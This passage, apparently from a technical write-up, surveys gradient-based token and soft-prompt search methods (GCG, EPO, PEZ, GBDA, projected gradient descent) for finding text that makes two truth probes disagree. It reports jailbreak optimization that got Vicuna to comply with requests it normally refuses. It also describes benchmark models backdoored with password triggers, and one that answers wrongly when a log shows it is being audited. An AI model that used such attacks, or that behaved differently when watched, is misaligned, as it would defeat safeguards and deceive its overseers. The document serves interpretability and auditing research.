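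*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used the gradient estimate before GCG did, to find single characters whose replacement would make a classifier mislabel news stories. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto moved the classifier's answer from "World" at 57% to "Sci/Tech" at 95%. To combine several changes, *HotFlip* used beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partly edited texts at each step, where greedy search keeps only one. It ranked the edits by their estimated effects and recomputed the gradient after each edit. With changes limited to 10% of the characters, beam search made the classifier mislabel more than 90% of the stories, even when a success required 90% confidence in the wrong answer. Greedy search did less well, particularly at high confidence.

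Ebrahimi and colleagues had much less success with whole words. They required a replacement to be the same part of speech as the original and close to it in embedding, and they excluded common function words. Under those rules they could create only 41 examples from a set of film-review sentences, 2% of the ones the classifier had got right. The rules were meant to preserve meaning. A search for disagreement doesn't need to do that, but it must still produce a sentence, and any rule that ensures this will also remove most of the available swaps.

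HotFlip relied on the estimate to rank its edits. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) added an exact check. At one position at a time, it shortlists the $k$ tokens with the best estimates, then runs $k$ forward passes to find which is actually best. It searched for a short string of tokens that, placed after any film review, would make a language model fill in a blank with a word indicating a positive or negative opinion. For the model RoBERTa, the best string was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which reached 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for a sensible template written by hand. The search produced unreadable text because the objective did not reward readability.

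GCG keeps the shortlist and the exact check but draws its candidates from all positions at once, so it no longer has to choose a position before testing whether a good swap exists there.

### One step by hand

Suppose embeddings have two coordinates. The token at one position has the embedding $(1,0)$, and the backward pass gives the gradient $(0.5,-1)$ there. Replacing it with a candidate at $(0,-1)$ changes the embedding by $(-1,-1)$, so the predicted gain is $0.5\times(-1)+(-1)\times(-1)=0.5$. A candidate at $(3,0)$ has a predicted gain of $1.0$, and one at $(1,1)$ has $-1.0$. With $k=2$, the shortlist contains $(3,0)$ and $(0,-1)$.

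The estimate treats the objective as a flat slope, and real objectives curve. Suppose that, as this one embedding varies, the objective is actually $x-x^2/4-y$. Its gradient at $(1,0)$ is $(0.5,-1)$, as required, and its value there is 0.75. A forward pass on each candidate would then give these results:

| Candidate | Predicted gain | Exact value | Exact gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,0)$ | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0 |
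| $(0,-1)$ | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| $(1,1)$ | −1.0 | −0.25 | −1.0 |

The token with the highest predicted gain, $(3,0)$, turns out to be worthless, and the second-ranked token, $(0,-1)$, is the better choice. The error from curvature grows with the square of the distance moved along the curved direction, and $(3,0)$ is two units along it while $(0,-1)$ is only one. The predicted gain also grows with distance, so the estimate tends to favour distant tokens, for which it is least reliable. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same weakness in its search algorithm, ARCA, by averaging the estimate over several randomly chosen tokens at the position instead of computing it only at the current one. Jones and colleagues conjecture that this reduces noise and approximates the objective better over long distances.

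Exact scoring corrects the order within the shortlist, but it cannot add back a token that the estimate left out. If $(1,1)$ had been the best of the three, a search with $k=2$ would still have missed it.

The two-probe objective adds its own error, even if the gradient predicts both scores perfectly. For a text with $a=b=0$, the derivative of $J$ is $0.5$ with respect to $a$ and $-0.5$ with respect to $b$. A swap that would raise $a$ to 1.16 and $b$ to 0.84 therefore has a predicted gain of $0.58-0.42=0.16$. The exact change in $J$ is about $-0.09$, because $b$ now clearly has the wrong sign. This should happen often, since most swaps move two highly correlated probes in the same direction. One remedy is to compute the gradients of $a$ and $b$ separately, predict both scores for every swap, and put the predictions into the formula for $J$. This removes the error due to the shape of $J$ but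 not the error due to the curvature of the model, and it takes another backward pass per round.

### How good is the shortlist?

The best measurements of how well the gradient ranks tokens come from Cardoso and colleagues, who studied sparse-autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B rather than truth probes. For each of 50 features, they took two recorded GCG runs, one that ended with a high activation and one that ended with a low activation. They returned to intermediate texts from these runs and generated 128 new token swaps, 64 of them from a GCG shortlist of 1,024 tokens. They then checked which gradient ranks the improvements came from.

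Within the shortlist, tokens that the gradient ranked low were about as likely to help as tokens it ranked high. But the top ranks supplied a disproportionate share of the total gain. The gradient seems to be better at finding the occasional large gain than at separating small gains from losses.

The shortlist is still of some use, because even the last of its 1,024 tokens ranks above most of the vocabulary. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, they found more improvements among the better-ranked ones. But the other 64 swaps came from the language model's predictions for that position, and their improvements were concentrated at both ends of the gradient ranking. The improving tokens at the bottom were mostly punctuation and formatting, which a GCG shortlist would have excluded.

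A truth probe may be an easier target than many of these features. Some sparse-autoencoder features respond almost only to a single token, so a search has little to guide it until it finds that token, whereas a linear probe gives every text a graded score. But GCG worked less well on features from later layers of Gemma, and truth probes tend to be most accurate in the middle layers of a model, not the first ones. Correlation between the probes adds another difficulty. I expect the noise in the ranking to carry over to probes, but not the exact proportions.

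### Different runs, different answers

Because the search tests so few swaps per round, its result depends on luck. Cardoso and colleagues measured how much by running GCG three times from the same text on each of 50 features, chosen mostly for their difficulty. For each feature, they divided the difference between the highest and lowest final activations by the largest activation recorded in ordinary text. The median spread was 0.20, so one run might reach 90% of the record and another 70% only because of the random draws.

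The starting text also mattered. They tried two, a fluent one written by a language model and one made of random tokens, and the fluent start led to the higher activation in 62% of configurations. This shows that a good start tends to remain good on other runs, but it is weak evidence that fluency is the reason, because they had picked these two texts for having the best and worst average results in an earlier benchmark.

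Thompson and colleagues saw a wider range when they ran EPO 60 times on one neuron of the language model Pythia-12B, starting each run from different random tokens. The highest activation per run varied from 2.4 to 10.2. The neuron reacts to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", and almost every text the search found with an activation above 5 contained a phrase of this kind. Below 5, many unrelated texts activated it. A researcher whose only run stopped at an activation of 4 could have misjudged what the neuron responds to.

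The same could happen with two truth probes. A weak disagreement from one run might depend on some incidental property of the text, while a stronger one from another run might reveal a real difference between truth and common belief. A single run that finds no disagreement is only weak evidence that none exists. If each run has a 5% chance of success, it takes about 45 independent runs to have a 90% chance of at least one success.

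Thompson and colleagues respond to this problem with restarts. Every 30 rounds, their program keeps one of its texts, discards the others and builds a new set of variants from the one it kept. The new texts are much worse at first, but within about 10 rounds they are typically better than the old ones.

### Better starts and separate groups

ADAPT, which Cardoso and colleagues built in response to their tests, changes how the search begins and how it chooses survivors. It builds its own starting texts by growing 5,000 single-token texts with beam search, using the language model's predictions to propose likely next tokens and keeping the texts that activate the feature most. It also inserts tokens in the middle to avoid repetitive texts like "foo foo foo". The main search begins from the best texts found at any stage of this process, so it starts in a promising region with tokens that are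 plausible in context under the model.

The beams run in three groups that stay separate throughout the search. Without this separation, slightly altered copies of one early success can outscore everything else, leaving the program refining ten versions of the same text. Cardoso and colleagues think this is partly why EPO did poorly in their comparison. In ADAPT, each group has two guaranteed places for its best texts. The remaining places go to the candidates that have improved most on their own group's previous best, up to a limit per group. This allows a low-scoring group that is improving quickly to gain places from a higher-scoring group that has stopped improving.

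Because the gradient ranking is unreliable, the main loop also uses swaps that the language model proposes without any gradient. Each round chooses between these and GCG swaps at random, with equal probability. The language model's swaps can supply punctuation that the gradient ranks too low. ADAPT reached higher activations than GCG on most features, but that comparison tested the whole method, so it can't separate the effect of the groups from the effect of the better starts.

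Most of this carries over directly to two probes, with $J$ in place of the feature's activation. Each group could also start from statements about a different subject, such as geography, botany or history, so that a strong disagreement in one subject would not end the search in the others.

### When several tokens must change together

Better starting texts matter most when no single token swap helps. As an example, we assume that the idealized probes A and B, which track truth and common belief respectively, both give scores of $+2$ or $-2$. The search starts from "Whales are mammals", and the goal is "Bananas are berries". For simplicity, we treat each word as one token.

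| Text | $a$ | $b$ | $\min(a,-b)$ | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whales are mammals | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2.25 |
| Bananas are mammals | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2.25 |
| Whales are berries | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2.25 |
| Bananas are berries | 2 | −2 | 2 | −0.25 |

Changing either word alone turns a truth into an obvious falsehood, which both probes score as false, so the objective doesn't change. It jumps only when both words have changed. A search that judges one swap at a time therefore has no basis for choosing "Bananas are mammals" over thousands of other falsehoods with the same objective value. It would need only one swap if it started from "Bananas are fruits". Real probes give graded scores, so the objective would vary somewhat among the single-swap falsehoods, but that variation wouldn't necessarily favour swapping in "bananas".

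Testing pairs of swaps is impractical. A text of 10 tokens with 512 shortlisted tokens per position has 5,120 candidate single swaps but about 11.8 million candidate pairs. The shortlist might also miss the right pair, because the gradient estimates the effect of each token with all the others held fixed. Long or unusual words cause the same problem on a smaller scale. The search has to assemble a three-token word one token at a time, and the partial word may score no better than noise.

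Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) used passwords to measure the problem in *ContextBench*, a benchmark for this kind of search. They fine-tuned versions of a small Gemma model to answer science questions incorrectly whenever the prompt contained a certain password. The passwords were "flower", "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower", which are one, two and three tokens long. The search had to find text that made the wrong answers more likely, and it counted as a success if the text contained the password.

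| Method | One token | Two tokens | Three tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 5.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |

The gap between the two methods means little because it amounts to one or two of the 50 outputs that Graham and colleagues evaluated per method. The zeros are more informative, and Graham and colleagues attribute them to the lack of any reward until the complete phrase appears, a purer form of the plateau in the banana example. Starting every run from the same cheerful greeting may have made things worse, since the starting text matters a great deal in the other experiments.

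Some of the texts made the models answer incorrectly without containing the password. One inserted a different question before the real one, which confused the model. A search on two truth probes could similarly find text that separates their scores for reasons unrelated to truth.

The most encouraging result for truth probes comes from another model in the same benchmark, one that answered incorrectly when a log entry in the prompt indicated that someone was auditing it. When EPO targeted the model's output, it never produced text that resembled such an entry. Graham and colleagues then trained a linear probe to detect the audit entries and ran EPO on the probe's direction instead. The resulting texts were much closer to real audit entries and triggered the incorrect answers in nearly 100% of cases. Presumably a text that hints at an audit already raises the probe's score a little, so EPO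 can make progress by swapping one token at a time.

This experiment needed a probe trained on examples of the trigger, which someone looking for an unknown trigger wouldn't have. That isn't an obstacle for truth probes, because they exist before the search begins. But the search in this experiment had only one direction to follow. Two probes that mostly agree reward partial progress toward making a statement more or less plausible much more than partial progress toward the specific combination of words that separates them.

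A search can get past a plateau by making larger moves. Graham and colleagues built two variants of EPO that periodically have a language model rewrite many tokens at once, then resume single-token swaps. A search can also return to the embeddings and take ordinary gradient steps there, which change every position together, then convert the result back to real tokens.

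## Soft prompts and optimization in embedding space

A soft prompt is a sequence of freely chosen vectors that the model receives in place of token embeddings. Gradient ascent can change all of them at once, which avoids the plateau in the banana example. But the search must eventually convert the vectors into tokens, which often removes the disagreement between the probes.

### Free vectors instead of tokens

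A soft prompt of length $n$ is a sequence of vectors $P=(p_1,\dots,p_n)$, each with the same dimension $d$ as a token embedding. The program skips the embedding lookup and passes $P$ directly to the first layer. Everything after that works as in token search, so the objective is still $J$, computed from the probe scores $a(P)$ and $b(P)$.

Each round replaces $p_i$ with $p_i+\eta\,\partial J/\partial p_i$ at every position that is allowed to change, where $\eta$ is the step size. The other positions keep their real embeddings.

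*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) shows how much easier optimizing in embedding space can be than searching over tokens. The task was to find a 20-token suffix that moves a model's activations to a target associated with German output. When 20 free vectors replaced the tokens, 150 gradient steps produced German on 29 of 30 prompts with Gemma-2-2B and 28 of 30 with Qwen3-1.7B. The discrete search did worse against the same target, so the paper concludes that the restriction to tokens limited the search. Doubling the strength of the target cut Qwen3's result to 21 of 30 because the model began to return empty outputs. Its activations had probably become too extreme to decode. A linear probe returns a score for any activation, however abnormal, so its output would not reveal this problem.

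### A gap in two dimensions

Suppose a text has a single token whose embedding is the point $(x,y)$, and the probes' scores are

$$a=x+f,\qquad b=x-f,\qquad f=2-2(y-1)^2$$

Increasing $x$ raises both scores, while $f$ pushes them apart. The vocabulary has three tokens.

| Input | Position | $a$ | $b$ | $\min(a,-b)$ | $J$ | Distance from best vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best free vector | $(0,1)$ | 2 | −2 | 2 | −0.25 | 0 |
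| "oak" | $(1,0)$ | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1.63 | 1.41 |
| "fig" | $(1.5,1)$ | 3.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.50 | 1.50 |
| "tin" | $(-1.2,2)$ | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.73 | 1.56 |

The probes disagree confidently on the best free vector. Its nearest token is "oak", which both probes score as true. The fall in $J$ from −0.25 to −1.63 is the discretization gap. The token "fig" separates the probes weakly but is slightly further away. Other common measures of closeness don't select "fig" either, since the token with the largest dot product with $(0,1)$ or the smallest angle to it is "tin", which both probes score as false.

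### PEZ: projecting inside the loop

One way to avoid a large gap at the end is to project to the nearest tokens after every step. But if the nearest token is the one the step started from, the projection undoes the step and the search never moves. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, solve this with an algorithm called PEZ, which keeps a soft copy of the text alongside the real one:

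1. Start the soft copy at the embeddings of some real tokens.
2. Find the token nearest to each vector in the soft copy. These tokens form the real text.
3. Compute the objective and its gradient at the real text.
4. Apply the gradient step to the soft copy.
5. Return to step 2, and project one last time at the end.

The idea comes from training networks with binary weights, where optimizers keep a continuous copy of each weight so that small updates can add up.

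For example, PEZ might start at "oak" with a step size of 0.1. The gradient there is about $(-0.46,4)$, so the soft copy moves to $(0.95,0.4)$. The nearest token is still "oak", so the next step uses the same gradient and moves the copy to $(0.91,0.8)$, where the nearest token is "fig". If the program had reset the copy to its nearest token after every step, it would have stayed at "oak". The gradient at "fig" then moves the copy to the left, and eight steps later its nearest token is "oak" again. As with GCG, the program should therefore save the best text it visits. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) does this in its comparison of optimizers, running PEZ for 3,000 steps and returning the highest-scoring prompt.

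An experiment by Wen and colleagues also suggests that free vectors can satisfy an objective without capturing what it is meant to measure. They optimized eight-token prompts to match an image according to CLIP, a model that compares text with images, then gave the prompts to the image generator Stable Diffusion. They used a larger CLIP model to measure how similar the new images were to the originals. On images from the LAION dataset, PEZ prompts scored 0.70 and soft prompts of the same length scored 0.41, even though the generator and the CLIP model used for optimization share a text encoder. A soft prompt could also make two truth probes disagree without resembling any statement.

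### GBDA: a distribution over tokens

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, optimize a probability distribution over texts instead of a single text. In their method, GBDA, position $i$ has one adjustable number $\Theta_{ij}$ for each token $j$ in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. Drawing a token from the distribution is a discrete choice with no useful gradient, so GBDA draws a set of weights instead:

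$$\tilde\pi_{ij}=\frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij})/T\big)}{\sum_v\exp\big((\Theta_{iv}+\varepsilon_{iv})/T\big)}$$

The $\varepsilon_{ij}$ are noise from a Gumbel distribution, and $T$ is a temperature. The model receives the weighted average of the embeddings, $\sum_j\tilde\pi_{ij}E_j$, and the gradient flows back to $\Theta$. At a low temperature nearly all the weight falls on one token, so the average is close to a real embedding. When the optimization ends, the program draws real tokens from the final probabilities and tests each resulting text. Guo and colleagues warn that these texts can fail even when the optimized objective looks good.

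A distribution can help with the plateau between "Whales are mammals" and "Bananas are berries". Let $p$ be the probability of "Bananas" rather than "Whales", and $q$ the probability of "berries" rather than "mammals". Since $J$ is $-0.25$ for the sentence with both new words and $-2.25$ for the other three, its average is $-2.25+2pq$. Raising $p$ therefore improves the average at a rate of $2q$, even though swapping in "Bananas" alone gains nothing. If "berries" starts at $q=0.00001$, roughly its share of a uniform distribution over 100,000 tokens, that rate is only 0.00002.

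That calculation averages over real sentences, but the model in GBDA receives averages of embeddings, which can produce very different results. In the two-dimensional example, both probes score "oak" as true and "tin" as false, so they agree on each token. But they disagree on an equal mixture of the two, which lies at $(-0.1,1)$ and gives $a=1.9$ and $b=-2.1$. The optimizer could settle on this mixture, even though drawing a token from it would never produce a disagreement.

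Token distributions have an advantage over free vectors if the two probes read different models. The models' embedding spaces are different, so the same free vector would mean something different in each. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) handles this for two models with a common vocabulary by applying the same softmax weights to each model's own embeddings.

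### Projected gradient descent on token mixtures

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, adjust the weights directly. Each position has one weight per token, none of them negative and all of them together adding up to 1. With the two-probe objective, a round works as follows:

1. Feed the mixed embeddings to the model and take a gradient step on the weights. Some may now be negative, or their sum may no longer be 1.
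2. Replace the weights at each position with the closest valid set, by subtracting a constant from all of them and setting any negative results to zero. For example, $(0.9,0.5,0.1,-0.1)$ becomes $(0.7,0.3,0,0)$.
3. Push the weights away from an even mixture, towards a target value of the Gini index, $1-\sum_j w_j^2$. The index is 0.42 for $(0.7,0.3)$, and a target of 0.32 would change these weights to $(0.8,0.2)$.
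4. Take the token with the largest weight at each position, compute $J$ for this real text, and save the text if it is the best so far.

The subtraction removes most tokens from consideration. In an example from Geisler and colleagues, it helped narrow the choice at each position from about 65,000 tokens to about 10.

Later work has varied both projections. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) ties the strength of the push in step 3 to the gap between the objective's values on the mixture and on real tokens. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) points out that step 2 measures closeness by ordinary Euclidean distance, which suits probabilities poorly when many of them should be near zero. *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (2025) instead multiplies each weight by an exponential of its gradient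 and rescales the results. The weights always stay above zero, so this update doesn't produce a shortlist by itself.

Geisler and colleagues tested their method by looking for prompts that made Vicuna, a chat model, comply with requests it would normally refuse. Within 60 seconds per prompt, projected gradient descent succeeded 87% of the time, GCG 83% and GBDA 40%. They credit most of the improvement over GBDA to optimizing the weights directly. Encouraging fewer tokens lowered the average loss from 0.085 to 0.078, a difference smaller than the standard errors of about 0.01. Even with these projections, they found real prompts much harder to find than relaxed ones. GBDA and PEZ both trail most token-search methods in the equal-compute comparison in *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026).

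### How often the effect survives

Nobody seems to have measured the discretization gap for two truth probes, so the evidence comes from single neurons and from models' outputs. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, used the Gumbel-softmax method to raise the activation of individual neurons in BERT. They started from one of the ten sentences in a large corpus that activated the neuron most, and gradually lowered the temperature. One successful run raised the activation from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but many others ended with a lower activation than they started with, particularly when the search could change the whole sentence.

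They recorded the activation for the mixture and for its top-ranked tokens at each stage. Early on, the mixture activated the neuron far more than the tokens did. Lowering the temperature narrowed this gap, but it could also eliminate the best token. In one run, "hands" would have activated the neuron most, but it had almost no weight, and the search was left with three fragments of words that barely activated it. Another neuron was strongly activated by "for" but not by the tokens with the most similar embeddings, so projecting to a near neighbour would have lost most of the activation.

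The earlier *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) had been more successful with Gumbel-softmax search, which activated neurons in a model called Imaginet more than a simple corpus search did. Bäuerle and Wexler suggest that BERT's greater complexity may explain the difference. Thompson and colleagues cite Bäuerle and Wexler's failure as one reason for searching over tokens in EPO.

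Results from 2025 and 2026 are also mixed. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) optimized an embedding to disrupt a model's reasoning, then replaced it with the nearest tokens. This typically returned the loss to its level before the optimization. The tokens were often farther from the embedding than it could move without losing its effect, as in the two-dimensional example.

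*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a model that processes images and text. After the researchers replaced every trained vector with its nearest text token, the prompt still beat the model's baseline on 6 of 8 detection datasets. Ordinary words can describe what to look for in an image, which may be why so much of the effect survived. It's unclear whether words can also describe the difference between two truth probes.

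The text nearest to a soft prompt can also misrepresent what the prompt does. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained soft prompts for GPT-2 on five classification tasks while penalizing each prompt's distance from one of 62 irrelevant texts. On average, the words recovered from the prompts matched the chosen text with an overlap score of at least 94%, while accuracy fell by less than 2% relative to unconstrained prompts. On a five-way task of rating the sentiment of film reviews, one prompt whose nearest text was a line of computer code had an accuracy of 50.5%, compared with an average of 50.3% for unconstrained prompts.

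This is possible because infinitely many vectors are nearest to the same token, and a deep model can respond very differently to each of them. The effect was stronger in larger models, with the accuracy loss falling from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest. Khashabi and colleagues conclude that it is a poor objective to combine a soft prompt's performance with the readability of its nearest text, because an optimizer can satisfy both with text unrelated to the task. A search for text that makes two probes disagree should therefore compute $a$, $b$ and fluency on the same real tokens before accepting a result.

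### What a soft result proves

Every text of $n$ tokens is also a soft prompt, the one made of its own embeddings. Token mixtures include all texts, and free vectors include all mixtures, so

$$\max_{\text{texts}}J\;\le\;\max_{\text{mixtures}}J\;\le\;\sup_{\text{free vectors}}J$$

The supremum on the right is the smallest value that no free vector exceeds. If we knew it was low, we could conclude that no text of that length can produce a confident disagreement. But a search only gives the best value it found, which may be well below the supremum. If that value is high, the model can produce activations on which the probes disagree, though there may be no sentence that produces them. A low value doesn't rule out such a sentence, even after repeated searches, because the optimizer may have stopped at a local maximum each time.

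A high value should also be easy to obtain. Near a starting point with $a=b=0$, suppose the gradients of $a$ and $b$ with respect to the whole input have the same length $\ell$ and the cosine of the angle between them is $c$. If the scores change linearly, the shortest move that takes $a$ to $2$ and $b$ to $-2$ has length

$$\frac{2\sqrt2}{\ell\sqrt{1-c}}$$

Raising $a$ alone to 2 takes a move of length $2/\ell$, and separating the probes at $c=0.95$ takes a move about 6.3 times as long. Free vectors can usually move that far because they don't have to match real token embeddings. Unless the gradients are almost parallel, a successful soft search mostly confirms that the probes are not identical.

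### Where soft search is still useful

Soft search is more informative as a quick first test when it includes a control. The researcher trains two more probes with the same method on random halves of the same data, then runs the same search on them. If free vectors separate the control pair just as easily, separating probes A and B isn't evidence that they track different things. Comparing the number of free vectors each pair requires gives a finer test. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) uses such a count to measure how accessible a behaviour is to a model, and treats a behaviour that needs only one vector as trivially accessible. If the search can't separate A and B at all, the first things to check are whether the probes are nearly identical and whether gradients from both reach the input.

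Limiting how far each vector can move from its original token's embedding can help choose starting texts for a token search. After each step, the program pulls any vector that is more than $r$ away back to that distance. If $r is less than half the distance to the nearest other token, mapping each vector to its nearest token always returns the original text, so the search can't find a new sentence. It can still show how small a change makes the probes disagree, and sentences that need only a small change may be good starting texts. That ranking needs testing, because Khashabi and colleagues found effective vectors close to every text they tried.

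Soft search can also supply the candidate tokens. In the two-dimensional example, taking the nearest token gives "oak", but scoring the two nearest finds "fig". For longer texts, the program can list several nearby tokens at each position, or the ones with the largest weights in a mixture. Ten candidates at each of 10 positions still allow 10 billion texts, so a method such as GCG has to search among them. Starting from words that the soft search optimized together gives such a method a better chance of finding a pair such as "Bananas" and "berries".

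## Penalties that keep the text fluent

None of the objectives so far rewards readable text. A token search that maximizes disagreement alone usually produces a string of word fragments that nobody can judge true or false. The usual remedy is a fluency penalty, which lowers the score of text that has low probability under a language model.

### Disagreement minus surprise

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The negative logarithm of that probability is the token's surprise, and the average surprise over a text is its mean cross-entropy:

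$$C(t)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Suppose a model gives "Bananas" a probability of 0.002 at the start of a text, "are" a probability of 0.25 after "Bananas", and "berries" a probability of 0.012 after "Bananas are". The surprises, which are the negative natural logs of these probabilities, are 6.2, 1.4 and 4.4. Their mean, the cross-entropy, is 4.0, and its exponential, the perplexity, is about 55.

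The penalized objective subtracts a multiple of the cross-entropy from the disagreement:

$$L_\lambda(t)=D(t)-\lambda\,C(t)$$

Here $D$ can be any of the disagreement measures above, and $\lambda\ge0$ sets the weight on fluency. The table shows $L_\lambda$ for three invented texts, with $D=\min(a,-b)$.

| Text | $D$ | $C$ | $\lambda=0.1$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
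| berrybanan botanisch !false peel | 3.5 | 9 | 2.6 | −1.0 | −10.0 |
| Bananas are berries | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 0 | −4.0 |
| It is one of the best in the world | 0.2 | 2 | 0 | −0.8 | −2.8 |

The gibberish wins when $\lambda$ is below 0.3, the banana sentence between 0.3 and 0.9, and the generic sentence above 0.9. Raising $\lambda$ can never increase the disagreement of the best text. Let $t_1$ be the best text at $\lambda_1$ and $t_2$ the best at a larger weight $\lambda_2$. Each scores at least as high as the other at its own weight, and adding those two inequalities gives

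$$(\lambda_2-\lambda_1)\,\big(C(t_1)-C(t_2)\big)\ge0$$

So $t_2$ is at least as fluent as $t_1$, and the inequality at $\lambda_1$ then implies $D(t_1)\ge D(t_2)$. This holds for exact optima. A real search stops at local optima, so a penalty could still raise $D$ if it helped the search avoid a poor one.

The right range for $\lambda$ depends on the scale of $D$. If we replace the minimum with the smooth objective $J$ and assume $a=-b$ in each text, the three values of $D$ become $-0.06$, $-0.25$ and $-1.20$. The banana sentence is then the best of the three for any $\lambda$ between about 0.04 and 0.47. The gibberish loses most of its advantage because $J$ rewards extreme scores only slightly more than moderate ones.

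### EPO: a different weight for every slot

The best $\lambda$ is hard to choose in advance because it depends on the target and on how fluent the reader needs the text to be. Thompson and colleagues designed EPO to search with many values of $\lambda$ at once. EPO takes its shortlists and single-token swaps from GCG. A run on two probes would go as follows.

1. Choose $M$ weights, $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_M$, one for each slot in the population, and fill the slots with texts of $n$ tokens.
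2. For each text, compute the gradient of the penalized objective and shortlist $k$ tokens per position. The gradient includes the fluency term, so the shortlist already favours plausible tokens.
3. Make $r$ children of each text, each with one token replaced from the shortlist.
4. Compute $D$ and $C$ exactly for all $Mr$ children.
5. For each weight $\lambda_i$, put the child with the highest $L_{\lambda_i}$ in slot $i$. The same child may fill several slots.
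6. Return to step 2. At each of the periodic restarts described earlier, draw a weight at random and keep the best text under that weight.

Thompson and colleagues got substantially worse results when they required a different child in every slot. But allowing repeats lets the population fill with near-copies, a problem ADAPT addresses by using separate groups.

Their experiments used 12-token texts, 300 rounds, $M=8$, $r=32$ and $k=512$, so each round tested 256 children. The eight weights were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. Each restart used a weight drawn uniformly between 0.667 and 6. Given the three texts in the table, the two lowest weights would select the gibberish and the next two the banana sentence. The other four would select the generic sentence, so half of the slots would go to a text on which the probes barely disagree.

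Thompson and colleagues chose these settings for targets on roughly the same scale as cross-entropy, and note that other targets need different settings or rescaling. They did not tune the settings systematically, but in their experience EPO produces unreadable text when the settings are poor. With a smaller $k$, it converged faster, but to significantly less fluent text. They also found that computing the cross-entropy with a larger language model gave more understandable results. This model can differ from the one the probes read, provided both split text into the same tokens.

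### Reading the Pareto frontier

A run produces a Pareto frontier, the set of texts for which no other text found is both more fluent and higher on the target. Selecting texts by a weighted sum can miss part of this frontier. For example, a fourth text with $D=1$ and $C=3.2$ would be on the frontier, because none of the three texts in the table is better on both measures. But it wouldn't have the highest score at any $\lambda$. Even at $\lambda=0.9$, where the banana sentence and the generic sentence tie at $-1.6$, it would score $-1.88$. The program should therefore save every text it scores and compute the frontier from the full list.

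One of EPO's frontiers shows the trade-off. Thompson and colleagues searched for text that would make the model Pythia-12B predict "dog" next, rejecting any text that contained the word. The target was the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "dog" minus its score for the most likely alternative.

| Logit difference | Perplexity | Text |
|---|---|---|
| −1.58 | 72 | animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a |
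| 3.24 | 208 | canine not running is shown by 1. >The |
| 4.57 | 6,718 | canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The |

To find the normal range of perplexity, they measured the cross-entropy of 12-token slices of the Pile, the text collection Pythia was trained on. The mean was 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1. They treat anything below 6, about two standard deviations above the mean, as ordinary text. The middle text in the table passes with a cross-entropy of 5.3, although it isn't a sentence. The Pile includes code, lists and fragments of web pages, so this threshold is a weak test of whether a person can read a text. The normal range also depends on length, because the first tokens of a text have little context to predict them from. A search for three-word statements would need a reference set of three-word statements.

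Thompson and colleagues also ran EPO on random directions in activation space, which have the same form as a linear probe. They measured alignment with each direction in standard deviations, computed over random-token prompts. When they accepted an alignment three standard deviations below the best one found, the optimized prompts had cross-entropies close to those of text from the Pile. EPO reached substantially lower alignments in the model's middle layers, where truth probes tend to work best.

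*Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* is closer still to the truth-probe setting, because one of its two methods runs EPO on a difference of class means. One class contains examples that show a trait such as sycophancy, the other contains examples that don't, and the method searches for prompts whose activations point away from the trait. The strongest prompts were often fragmented, multilingual or incoherent, so the paper uses cross-entropy only to measure how close a prompt is to the model's training data, not how readable it is. Starting from random tokens tended to give incoherent prompts, while starting from a short phrase such as "Please answer honestly" gave more fluent ones without much loss of effect. For two truth probes, the equivalent would be to start from ordinary factual sentences.

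### Thresholds and growing penalties

The generic sentence wins at high $\lambda$ because the penalty keeps rewarding fluency after the text is already fluent enough. A threshold $\tau$ prevents this:

$$L(t)=D(t)-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;C(t)-\tau\big)$$

With $\tau=6$, neither the banana sentence nor the generic sentence is penalized, so they score 2 and 0.2 for any $\lambda$. The gibberish exceeds the threshold by 3 and scores below the banana sentence once $\lambda$ is above 0.5. The result then depends much less on $\lambda$ and more on $\tau$.

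ADAPT, the method that Cardoso and colleagues built from beam search and token swaps, offers this threshold together with a weight that grows during the run. In round $u$ the weight is

$$\lambda_u=\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1+e^{-s(u-u_{\text{mid}})}}$$

where $u_{\text{mid}}$ is the round of steepest increase and $s$ sets how abrupt the increase is. Their runs lasted 25 rounds with $\lambda_{\max}=3$. If $u_{\text{mid}}=12$ and $s=0.5$, for example, the weight is 0.05 in round 4, 1.5 in round 12 and 2.95 in round 20. The search can therefore pass through ungrammatical text early on, when it may need to change several words before a new sentence makes sense.

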